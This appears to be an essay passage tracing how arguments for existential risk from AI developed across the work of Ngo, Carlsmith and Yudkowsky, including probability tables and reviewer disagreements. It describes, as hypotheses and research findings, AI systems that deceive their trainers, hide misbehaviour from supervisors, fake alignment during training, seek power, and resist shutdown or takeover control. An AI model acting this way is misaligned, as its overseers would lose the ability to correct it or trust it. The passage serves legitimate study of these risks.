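Omohundro had expected self-improving systems to end up maximising an explicit utility function. Ngo objected that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the idea does not help predict what a powerful AI would do. He distinguished an agent's own goals from its "design objectives", which are what its designers, or evolution, selected it to do well. Ants contribute to complex societies without understanding them, and an AI could likewise make a fortune on the stock market with no conception of money or of how its trades affect other people.

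Ngo described goal-directedness in terms of particular mental abilities rather than a utility function. A goal-directed system understands that it is part of the world (self-awareness), considers long sequences of actions (planning) and chooses between them by their outcomes (consequentialism), including outcomes distant in space and time (scale). It is unified in carrying out the plan it judges best (coherence) and changes the plan when circumstances change (flexibility). Each of these comes in degrees. A calculator probably has none of them, and a satnav that reroutes drivers around traffic has a little consequentialism. A very capable language model might have extensive knowledge of the world but no self-awareness.

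In Ngo's account, instrumental convergence applies only to an AI whose goals are large enough for power to help, and which would pursue power even when that leads somewhere extreme. He argued that such agency does not simply emerge from intelligence and that training has to select for it. He cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. It might therefore be easier to build AIs that do scientific research than AIs that have desires. But complex environments reward agents that plan ahead, and companies will want AIs that can work out for themselves how to do a broad job. Small-scale training also doesn't guarantee small-scale goals, since humans evolved in small groups and some now hope to influence the world for centuries. Ngo left open whether AIs would develop this kind of agency.

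A commenter asked how this fitted with Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the solar system into a computer to pursue its goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Ngo answered that the example "skips over the most important part", which is what it means to give an AI a goal. If engineers reward an AI for solving mathematical problems, and it never has a chance to seize resources during training, it might learn to solve problems by any means possible, or it might learn to solve them by thinking. He compared this to wanting a coffee. Ordering ten would make it slightly more certain that one arrives, but hardly anyone does this, even when money is no object, because people don't think of the goal as maximising a probability. Ngo saw no reason why an AI couldn't treat all its goals this way.

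Another commenter pointed out that Garfinkel had identified the same gap between what most possible agents would do and what engineers will build. Ngo liked the comparison but said he had not been thinking of Garfinkel's objection and had mainly wanted a better definition of agency. The change is not ad hoc, since it makes his own conclusion harder to reach.

### Training and the wrong goals

In the earlier case, the central difficulty was giving an AI an objective that matches human values. In machine learning, the objective function is a score that an algorithm uses to adjust the network during training. Ngo argued that designers should treat it as a tool for shaping the system's motivations, not as a specification of what they want. A system trained on a flawless objective might still learn some other goal that happened to earn the same score, and training could also produce a well-meaning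 system from an objective that nobody would want an AI to pursue literally. Ngo wanted AIs to be "intent aligned", meaning that they try to do what people want, even if they sometimes fail through incompetence.

Ngo gave several reasons why developers might not manage to give an AI the goals they intend. People often cannot recognise good behaviour when they see it, and human values are complicated. It is hard to produce training data that separates the intended goal from others that normally go along with it. Gaining influence may also be useful within the training tasks, so training may reward wanting it. Ngo thought inner misalignment was more likely when influence was useful in this way and when wanting it was simpler than wanting what the designers intended. Yudkowsky had already made the point, in his story about the tanks, that several rules can fit the same data. Ngo added conditions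 under which training should favour a particular wrong rule, which researchers can vary in an experiment.

For the last step, from misaligned AIs to loss of control, Ngo drew on both Bostrom's takeover scenarios and Christiano's "What failure looks like". He argued that the likelihood of losing control depends on the speed of takeoff, how well people understand their AI systems, how tightly they restrict them and whether they coordinate. His argument doesn't require a single project to lead the world. But his definition of superintelligence already assumes some of the conclusion, because an AI that can outthink all of humanity acting together is close to one that would win a conflict. The remaining uncertainty is whether people would let such a system come into existence before they could trust it. Ngo's plan was to build intent-aligned AIs that are better than people at safety and governance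 research, and until then to keep control by deploying only transparent systems in constrained ways.

### What readers made of it

The sequence was well received on LessWrong. One of the site's curators called it one of the best plain-language introductions to AI safety and was pleased that it combined perspectives that usually seemed to conflict. Rohin Shah, who drafted a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, thought it a good "updated case" for AI risk, though he would have made somewhat different points. The critical *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* also agreed with much of it.

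One reader challenged the claim that early work had become less relevant, asking why that should be true of orthogonality, instrumental convergence, the treacherous turn or Goodhart's law (a measure becomes unreliable once someone makes it a target). The reader suggested discussing Facebook's feed algorithm as a modern example. Another reader replied that orthogonality, at least, did not seem to apply, because no known training method looked capable of producing a paperclip maximiser. Training on many kinds of task might instead give a system many different values. That is a reason to doubt that the orthogonality thesis is much use for predicting what engineers will build, but it does not refute the thesis.

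A feed algorithm that promotes whatever people click on illustrates Goodhart's law well. It doesn't plan, though, so it can't illustrate the idea that a system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. In his sequence, Ngo kept instrumental convergence but restricted it to systems with enough agency. He objected less that the old ideas were false than that earlier writers had not connected them to training.

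### The 2022 paper

In August 2022 Ngo returned to the subject in a forum post, *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale*, which he then developed into a paper. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider one way a company might build AGI, which is to train a single large network on a huge body of text, then use reinforcement learning to improve it at a wide range of tasks on a computer. In the forum post, Ngo warned that AGIs "will likely" pursue very undesirable goals without substantial action to prevent it. In the paper, they "could learn" to do so. When a machine learning conference published the paper, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) described their subject more narrowly as the technical difficulty of fine-tuning such systems to pursue aligned goals.

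The paper opens with reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in how its trainers assign it. In one experiment, people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. People can spot that trick, but such tricks become much harder to spot if the system has what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls situational awareness, which includes knowing that it is a machine learning system and what its supervisors are looking for. It could then misbehave only where it expected nobody to notice. If supervisors penalised the misbehaviour they caught, they could not tell whether the system had stopped misbehaving or had learned to hide it better.

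Ngo and colleagues then define a network as having goals if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which plans would lead to them, and consistently chooses plans it expects to bring about some favoured set of outcomes. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar definition, which required a system to represent its objective "explicitly". Ngo criticised that definition in 2020 because it is hard to say what a human brain represents explicitly. The new definition avoids this problem by allowing the representations to be implicit in the network's weights.

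The bigger change is that the paper assumes more than the sequence did. The sequence left it uncertain whether AGI would be highly agentic. The paper gives reasons to expect that it would be, chiefly that planning makes good use of limited data and that developers will favour designs capable of it. It then assumes that capable systems will have goals of their own, some of them broad in scope. The evidence for this stronger premise was thin. The first versions relied heavily on networks that played games or found their way around mazes. Later versions acknowledge that robust planning was still an open problem for language models, and rest the argument on the expectation that it would become much more common.

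Misaligned goals could come from rewards that are wrong in consistent ways, from a system becoming fixated on the reward signal itself, or from features of the training tasks that merely accompany reward. As an example of the last, one game-playing agent learned to collect keys and open boxes in a world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with more keys than boxes, it kept skilfully collecting keys it could not use.

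The paper also has a fuller version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, called deceptive alignment. Suppose a network in training has the wrong goal. If it plans only one action ahead, it pursues that goal openly, gets a low reward, and the training algorithm changes the goal. If it plans far enough ahead, it does what its trainers want, because a high reward makes them more likely to deploy it and leaves its goal unchanged. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser also feigned friendliness. The new point is that training can reinforce the wrong goal, because that goal is producing the good behaviour.

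### Evidence from language models

An early version of the paper illustrated situational awareness with an anecdote in which ChatGPT, asked for the source code at its own web address, invented a program that called a language model much like itself. For later versions, Ngo and colleagues ran a proper test, asking GPT-4 whether various news articles could have been in its pretraining data. It classified every one correctly, and with explicit dates removed it could still use clues such as a person's change of job. A system would need an ability like this to behave differently after deployment, but having the ability doesn't show that it is inclined to use it that way. Ngo and colleagues also note that they tested only for text outside the pretraining data.

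For power-seeking, they cite work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, expressed a stronger desire to acquire resources and avoid changes to their goals. A model's stated desires may not predict its actions. Pan and colleagues studied actions in text-based social games and found that models fine-tuned to maximise their score took the most power-seeking ones. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well during training and badly once the date suggested deployment, and in the largest models this often survived safety training. This is good evidence that deceptive behaviour can persist, but little evidence about whether ordinary training would create it, since the researchers trained it in deliberately.

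The paper also cites a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. They proved that, in many environments, the best strategy for a randomly chosen reward function tends to lead to situations with more power. This makes part of Omohundro's informal argument precise. But Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows still applies, because training does not choose goals at random. Ngo and colleagues cite later work that extends the result to agents that learn their goals, which is closer to how AI systems would get goals through training.

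### The premises compared

The marks here are those of the comparison procedure, applied to the six premises of the earlier case and to Ngo's additional one.

| Premise | 2020 sequence | 2022 paper and later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Weakened: AIs speed up AI research, at an uncertain pace | Weakened: a short transition is plausible |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Replaced: many AIs could gain control in several ways | Replaced: sudden takeover or gradual loss of control |
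| Orthogonality | Kept, in the background | Kept: capability does not lead training to favour good goals |
| Instrumental convergence | Weakened: needs agency and large-scale goals | Same limits, with more support |
| Value specification | Replaced: training may instil the wrong goals | Replaced, with specific mechanisms |
| Treacherous turn | Not one of the four main premises | Strengthened: deception can protect a goal during training |
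| Agency | Added, and left uncertain | Strengthened: assumed for capable systems |

Ngo's most important change was to replace the argument about value specification, on which Bostrom's conclusion depended. He listed his view of objective functions first among his novel claims, so by the standard set out earlier, this part of the sequence is a new argument rather than a rewriting of the old one.

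His 2022 forum post is less clear about this. Its introduction describes it as a report that "translates previous arguments about misalignment into the context of deep learning". That is a fair description of what happened to instrumental convergence and the treacherous turn, but it fits value specification less well, even allowing for Yudkowsky's smiley-face example. Writing down a perfect objective would solve the problem as Bostrom posed it, but a network trained on that objective might still learn a different one.

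## What did Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report change?

Ngo wrote of "a significant chance" that humanity would lose control of the future, but did not say how large. The next restatement, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Carlsmith raised this to more than 10% in May 2022. He defined an existential catastrophe roughly as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, whether or not it kills everyone. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether he was right.

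Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought Ngo's sequence was the closest existing analysis to his own. He said he relied less than earlier writers on a very rapid rise in AI capability, on self-improvement and on one actor coming to dominate the world, and that he tried to do without utility functions. He wanted critics to be able to say which premise they rejected, and by how much.

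### Why power-seeking?

The first of the report's two stages gives a general picture of the problem. Carlsmith argues that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force, so building agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire". His examples of what this force can produce are Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and a huge copper mine in Utah, all of which people made on purpose and no other species could have made. He adds that the human brain is probably not the upper limit on intelligence, since it has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts and use neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second.

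Ngo had started from a similar comparison between species, but Carlsmith found it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no control over how evolution produced humans, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. Carlsmith therefore treated the comparison as a reason for caution and made his detailed case separately.

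Carlsmith's argument is specifically about AI systems that seek power. The wreck of a crashed plane stays where it is, and radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI system that wanted power would work against the people trying to stop it, perhaps with more skill than they had. A system that did not want power could still do a great deal of harm, but only with the power it already had, and it would not resist correction. Carlsmith found it hard to see why people would fail to contain such harm before it became an existential problem. His whole argument therefore depends on instrumental convergence, which was only one of several premises in the earlier case.

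### The systems the argument is about

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
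- **Strategic awareness.** Those models are good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the physical world.

A thermostat fails the planning test. So does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it writes the plan in pursuit of an objective. DeepMind's AlphaGo passes because it chooses moves by looking ahead, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. Carlsmith's rough test of strategic awareness is whether a system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, and whether it would use that prediction in its planning.

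An APS system can be better than people at a few important things and worse at the rest, which is a lower bar than Bostrom's superintelligence or Ngo's system that outthinks all of humanity. Carlsmith set the bar low on purpose and warned that some systems above it might not be very threatening. The lower bar avoids a weakness in Ngo's argument, whose definition of superintelligence came close to assuming that the system would win. Carlsmith has to argue separately that the system would win, and he gives this a probability well below one.

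Carlsmith includes the second and third properties because instrumental convergence depends on them. A system has a reason to seek power only if it plans and understands what power would do for its plans. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), whose claims correspond closely to Carlsmith's premises, lists situational awareness as a related precondition.

### The six premises

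All six premises concern the period up to 2070. Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying all six probabilities gives the probability that every premise is true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
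| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

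Carlsmith based the first figure on expert surveys and his colleagues' forecasts, and spent little time defending it. His main reason for the second was that people want AI to run companies, do research and act as personal assistants, which all seem to require planning and a broad understanding of the world. Existing training methods might also make systems with these abilities the easiest kind to build, or planning might emerge as a by-product of training a large network intensively enough. Most of his 20% doubt came from the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do the same work.

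The third premise replaces the old problem of value specification. Carlsmith calls a system "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it doesn't seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually meets. A system can meet this standard even if its values are imperfect and it would be dangerous in situations that never arise. Designers can therefore work on its objectives, limit its abilities, or control the circumstances in which people use it.

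In a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith gave two reasons why objectives remain hard to control. The first is that trainers have to use proxies. If people reward a system for behaviour they would rate ten out of ten, a system much cleverer than they are may learn to get tens by deceiving or manipulating them. The second is Ngo's point that a system can score well in training without caring about the score. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans want food, sex and status, and they use condoms. Garfinkel and other critics have questioned how much this example shows about AI training, since nobody was steering evolution. Carlsmith has said he does not consider it especially strong evidence about what happens when designers are intelligently trying to avoid the problem.

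Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40%, partly because training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to solve the problem, and partly because the premise is a comparison. Even if safe systems are hard to build, catastrophe also requires that unsafe ones look good enough to use. An unsafe system might pretend to be safe, but Carlsmith did not know how common such deception would be, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many failures. Companies might also deploy a system they had doubts about because it was profitable or a rival was about to deploy one.

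The fourth premise concerns a trillion-dollar disaster, about six times as costly as Hurricane Katrina, while the fifth concerns a permanent loss of control. Carlsmith expected smaller incidents before anything on the scale of the fourth, and they might lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements. There were precedents for such caution, since nuclear accidents had slowed the spread of nuclear power and governments had held back from human cloning. A system trying to take over might also need computing power, money, laboratories and human help, and a large project is hard to hide. But it might behave well for years after deployment and act only once other failures had weakened society. Careful companies could also fall behind if safe systems cost more or did less.

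On the last premise, Carlsmith allowed that a future shaped by AI might be good, and that people might one day be right to share power with AI systems. He objected to AI systems forcing this on humanity after people had lost control of them.

Carlsmith did not want readers to rely heavily on his overall probability estimate. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the estimate ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with had entered the field because they were already concerned.

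### From "default outcome" to a product

Part of the drop from "catastrophe is the default" to 5% comes from asking a different question. Bostrom asked what would happen if someone built a superintelligence without any successful effort to make it safe. Carlsmith asked what will happen by 2070, allowing for the chance that nobody builds such systems and for whatever people might do to prevent a catastrophe. If his first three premises are true, so that dangerous systems are both tempting and much easier to build than safe ones, his figures imply a probability of catastrophe of about 25%, which is well above 5% but still far from a default outcome.

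Carlsmith's report drops both the fast takeoff and the decisive strategic advantage as premises. He says that a rapid rise in capability would make the fifth premise more likely, since it would leave less time to learn from failures, but that catastrophe doesn't require one. Nor does it require a single dominant system, because the premise covers the combined power of many systems. By the marks used in the comparison procedure, he has weakened both premises, and his less confident conclusion matches the weaker support, as it should in a refinement.

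Orthogonality plays a much smaller part in Carlsmith's report than in the earlier case. He accepts it in principle but notes that intelligence and certain goals might still tend to go together in practice. He uses it mainly under the sixth premise, to answer people who expect an AI that took over to discover what is right and do it. The treacherous turn becomes one of several reasons someone might deploy a dangerous system.

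Carlsmith added premises about incentives and deployment. Bostrom's argument requires only that one project build a superintelligence with the wrong goal. Carlsmith's also requires that companies and governments want planning systems, and that they use unsafe ones despite having every ordinary reason to avoid causing a trillion-dollar disaster. These extra conditions lower the total probability of catastrophe. They also bring in evidence from economics and politics, which the earlier case made little use of.

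Carlsmith addressed the suspicion that the arguments for AI risk have shifted. He saw "some of this in some places", but thought the basic argument had stayed fairly constant, at least for him and for various others he knew. As he describes it, advanced agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were problematic, might have reasons to disempower people. He is right at that level of generality, but Bostrom's book and Carlsmith's report could both fit the description while disagreeing about most of the steps. His case for continuity is stronger for instrumental convergence, which he kept, than for the route to catastrophe, which he rebuilt. He didn't hide the changes, since he listed his main departures at the start of the report.

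Carlsmith kept the premise of instrumental convergence, which was the one some reviewers most wanted him to defend. Garfinkel was sceptical of the report's version, and the philosopher David Thorstad wanted more positive argument for it. Carlsmith later conceded that the report had somewhat neglected the related question of whether an AI that is not yet all-powerful would still seek power after weighing the possible gain against the risk of getting caught.

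### Does a long list of premises lower the answer?

Soares thought 5% was far too low, and he blamed the method as well as the individual figures. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that people who want to sound reasonable avoid probabilities near 100%. If they give each of *n* necessary steps about 50%, the combined probability is about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Yudkowsky had earlier named this the multiple-stage fallacy. The formula gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% was close to the geometric mean of the two.

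The mistake is clearest when the steps share a cause. Suppose that three things must go wrong for a disaster to happen, and that the people in charge are equally likely to be careless or careful. If they are careless, each thing goes wrong with probability 0.8, and if they are careful, with probability 0.2. Taken separately, each has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying three of those gives 0.125. The correct figure is

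0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26

which is about twice as high. The first failure is evidence that the people in charge are careless, so the probability of the second should rise to 0.68 and that of the third to about 0.76. With six steps instead of three, the separate estimates give 1.6% and the correct answer is about 13%.

Multiplying is valid if each figure really assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and Carlsmith defined his that way. But he, or anyone, may not be able to imagine those situations well enough to raise the later figures as far as they should. He anticipated this problem and added an appendix that compresses the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is again about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the first total was sound, because he had tried to keep his figures consistent across the versions and had grown used to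 thinking in six steps. He said that the exercise probably did little to remove the bias.

The appendix also states the argument in positive form, as a list of ways things could turn out well, and arrives at a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objected that any one item on this list is enough to save humanity, so moderate probabilities for each raise the overall estimate of safety. He suggested listing what survival requires instead. If survival requires all of at least 20 years of preparation, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at only 22.5%. Soares used these numbers as an illustration and did not hold them himself.

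Carlsmith found the example helpful, but answered that people might survive without all three. For instance, a research community that wasn't very competent could still solve an easy problem. He said that some claims do require several separate things to happen, and that the skill lies in dividing a claim into its natural parts. Multiplying the probabilities is right, for example, when someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He also thought that almost any story of an AI catastrophe involves the last three premises, and he doubted that more than half the risk came from routes his list left out.

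The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He wanted to ask how likely humanity is to reach a "win condition", a term strategy board game players use for a position from which they can be fairly confident of winning. Here it would mean a position in which *nobody* will deploy a system that takes over. Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture one system or group of systems and ask whether it would succeed, which makes it easy to forget how many companies and governments may get the chance to deploy one. Carlsmith agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on the need for such a stable position. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future was too broad a task, since it would bring in human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that one can ask which positions would be stable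 enough to avoid catastrophe without asking whether they are the best ones.

Soares also put his own rough figures on both versions, and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. The longer list lowered his answer, but by much less than the gap between him and Carlsmith, so most of that gap must come from what they believe about AI and about how people would respond to it. Forecasters also have a reason to divide questions into steps, since a vivid story can seem more likely than its parts allow. The objection is a good reason to treat 5% as uncertain and possibly too low, but it doesn't show that the true figure is high.

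### Reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked a number of people to review the report and told them in its form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, that even rough probabilities were better than words such as "plausible" or "significant risk". Twelve reviewers' overall probabilities ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's 77%, a more than millionfold difference. Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he filled in his own figures before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later adjusted to about 4%. The wide disagreement among reviewers makes it understandable that the AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that the report represents its community.

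In 2023 the company Good Judgment put the same six premises to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Open Philanthropy paid for the survey, which was nearly the same as the earlier reviewers', with an added question about the multiple-stage fallacy.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Lifland | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 65% | 30% |
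| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% | 15% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 90% | 50% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 80% | 30% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% | 75% |
| All six | 5% | 1% | 30% | 0.4% |

The superforecasters thought the first half of the argument was more likely than Carlsmith did. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, but those for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, against his 25%. They expected people to build systems that were useful, tempting to deploy and hard to make safe, but to manage the risks. The largest disagreement was over disempowerment, where Carlsmith's figure was eight times theirs. They also gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith had thought nearly certain.

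Multiplying the superforecasters' six figures gives about 0.2%, lower than their stated total of 1%. A group's typical figures for separate premises need not multiply to its typical total. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, which together imply about 2.4%. If Soares's objection is right, a direct question should produce a higher answer than a chain of six, but this question also covered 130 more years, which could also explain the higher answer.

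Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view, because their written arguments had not changed his mind much and he was unsure how far to trust their record as a guide to questions that take decades to resolve. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. These are fair reasons for not deferring to the superforecasters, but the exercise still counts against treating the later premises as obvious.

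Several reviewers explained their low figures with arguments like those in Garfinkel's interview. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a critic of the report's timelines, thought correction would be relatively easy unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. The philosopher David Wallace suspected that nobody would learn how to build APS systems without also learning a lot about their goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave a total of 65%, thought there were many ways for the world to miss the warnings. Soares expected few warnings, because he thought a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone. He added that the COVID-19 pandemic had cost far more than a trillion dollars and hadn't led governments to ban risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found the comparison "fairly compelling", but thought an AI that had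 tried and failed to kill everyone would frighten governments into drastic action.

### The higher estimate and the shorter version

In notes added in May 2022, Carlsmith gave a new estimate of more than 10%, but he didn't explain it or give new figures for the six premises. He may have revised the fifth premise. In his exchange with Soares, he said he was thinking of doing so because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI may be much closer to losing control altogether than he had assumed. If he changed only that premise, its probability would have to rise from 40% to about 78% for the total to reach 10%. The report was designed to show where people disagree, but without a new breakdown, readers can't tell whether he changed only that premise or became more pessimistic about several.

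In March 2023 he announced an edited version, less than half as long, which appeared in the open-access collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Thorstad, the most sceptical of the reviewers, co-edited the collection. The conclusion, which Carlsmith quoted in *Shorter version of report on existential risk*, keeps the image of playing with fire and the structure of the argument. He argues that powerful AI agents will more likely than not become feasible within his lifetime, that many groups will have strong incentives to build them, and that it is "quite plausible" that they will be hard to align, that people will deploy them anyway and that attempts to contain them will fail. His estimate of the overall risk has risen to "greater than 10%". An online digest, *Summary*, presents the case as three events instead of six premises. These changes make the argument easier to read without altering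 what it depends on.

### The premises in 2026

Events have largely settled the first two premises. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and in parts of mathematics, programming and hacking these agents outperform nearly all human experts. Carlsmith's definition is loose enough that one could still dispute whether they meet it, since he wanted systems able to automate such tasks almost completely. But most of his doubt about incentives came from the possibility that industry would get by with narrow tools that do not plan, and that has not happened.

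Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises Carlsmith's original total from 5% to about 10%. The early date also affects the third premise, which he had put at only 40% partly because 50 years was a long time to make progress on alignment. Researchers have had far less time than that. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is relevant to the fifth premise, because the speedup affects how long people would have to correct a failure.

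Nobody has yet seen misaligned power-seeking cause anything like a trillion dollars of damage, so the fourth premise is still a forecast, as are the two after it. Garfinkel's figures give an overall probability of about 1.7%, and Lifland's give about 51%, if the first two premises are granted. Nearly all the remaining disagreement is about whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would be tempted to deploy, and whether people would notice and correct the failures in time.

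## Was anything in the 2022 List of Lethalities new?

In June 2022, a few weeks after Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, Yudkowsky posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". It lists 43 numbered reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, but gives no chain of premises and no overall probability. Yudkowsky said he had failed several times to write a well-organised version because readers disagreed about which points had to come first, and some were upset if theirs did not. He called the result "a poorly organized list of individual rants". The LessWrong user "lc" reviewed it in April 2026, in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, and still considered it Yudkowsky's most authoritative explanation of his views.

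Yudkowsky also complained that nobody else had written the list. After 21 years of work on the subject, he took the lack of any similar document as a sign that no one in the field could replace him. He said he had worked the problems out "using the null string as input", meaning that nobody had argued him into noticing them. Other researchers replied that they had been publishing the same points for years, and one, Evan Hubinger, tried to show this item by item.

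### The preamble

Yudkowsky began with three preliminary points, numbered −3 to −1. In the first, he said he would not argue for orthogonality or instrumental convergence. He wrote that anyone who did not already see why they were true needed a different introduction.

Next he set a low standard for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that did one sufficiently important job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not ask for a proof of safety, or for an AI that shared human values exactly. He thought nearly all the difficulty was in getting the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty, and that a project that managed this could probably reduce the risk to under 5% with only slightly more effort.

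Yudkowsky also thought alignment was possible in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he wrote, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He drew a comparison with the function that determines how strongly each unit in a neural network responds to its input. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, a complicated function that worked badly in networks with many layers, before the field found and adopted a much simpler one, max(*x*, 0), that works far better. He expected people to build the first dangerous AI with methods like the sigmoid, before they had found the simpler ones that work better.

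### The first critical try

The first nine items are about the situation developers face. Item 3 introduces the first critical try, which is the first time anyone runs a system at what Yudkowsky called a "dangerous" level of intelligence, meaning a level at which an unaligned system would kill everyone. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but if they have made a bad enough mistake, nobody will be alive to correct it. Yudkowsky thought most of the danger came from being unable to retry. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a century which ideas worked, as they usually do in science.

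Bostrom's treacherous turn is one way a first critical try could go wrong. Yudkowsky's idea is broader because it doesn't require the AI to deceive anyone. Developers could be mistaken about what a system had learned, and the mistake would be just as irreversible.

Yudkowsky also thought there was a deadline, because he expected five other developers to become able to destroy the world within two years of the leading one. His reasons were that suitable chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. An agreement among the largest developers would only delay this unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. A careful developer could build a weak and harmless system, but this would not prevent a careless developer from building a stronger one.

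Yudkowsky concluded that a careful project would have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building an unaligned one. His example was destroying every graphics processor, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He did not advocate this, and chose it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the system would need to be. He argued that any AI capable of a pivotal act could also kill everyone, so a project could not rely on its system being too weak to do harm. In the earlier case, a decisive strategic advantage was a danger. Yudkowsky still feared an AI that had one, but he now thought a careful project would need something similar.

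Yudkowsky's 2022 illustration of how a superintelligence might win resembles the one in his 2008 chapter. In the 2022 version, the superintelligence uses technology of its own design to kill everyone before they know of any conflict.

### The technical difficulties

Items 10 to 36 are the technical core. The first few are about whether good behaviour in training will carry over to dangerous conditions. Trainers can't penalise a system after it has killed them, so they have to train it where mistakes are survivable and hope that what it learned still holds when it has far more options. They can't train it on the real task either, because they can't let it fail at a pivotal act a thousand times.

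Some problems may also appear too late to study. Yudkowsky's rough guess was that systems would begin deliberately deceiving their programmers about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems that emerge as capability grows. Around half the problems would then emerge only after systems had begun to deceive people. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all of them and find solutions that still worked in much more capable systems. In item 15, he added that a rapid gain in capability could simultaneously break many of the conditions that alignment depends on. His evidence was that contraception and much else that evolution had not prepared humans for arrived in one burst, late in the development of the species.

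Item 16 is inner misalignment, which Ngo had also put near the centre of his case. Yudkowsky added that the reward signal is itself unreliable, because a system can get a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who assign it. Those people also make systematic errors, which a good learner will learn too.

Item 21 explains why more capable systems might become less aligned. Yudkowsky's summary was that capabilities generalise further than alignment. A system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, and training corrects them, which pushes the system towards a single accurate picture of the world. But if a wrong goal produces the right behaviour in every training case, training does not correct it. In conditions unlike its training, the system may therefore remain competent but stop behaving well.

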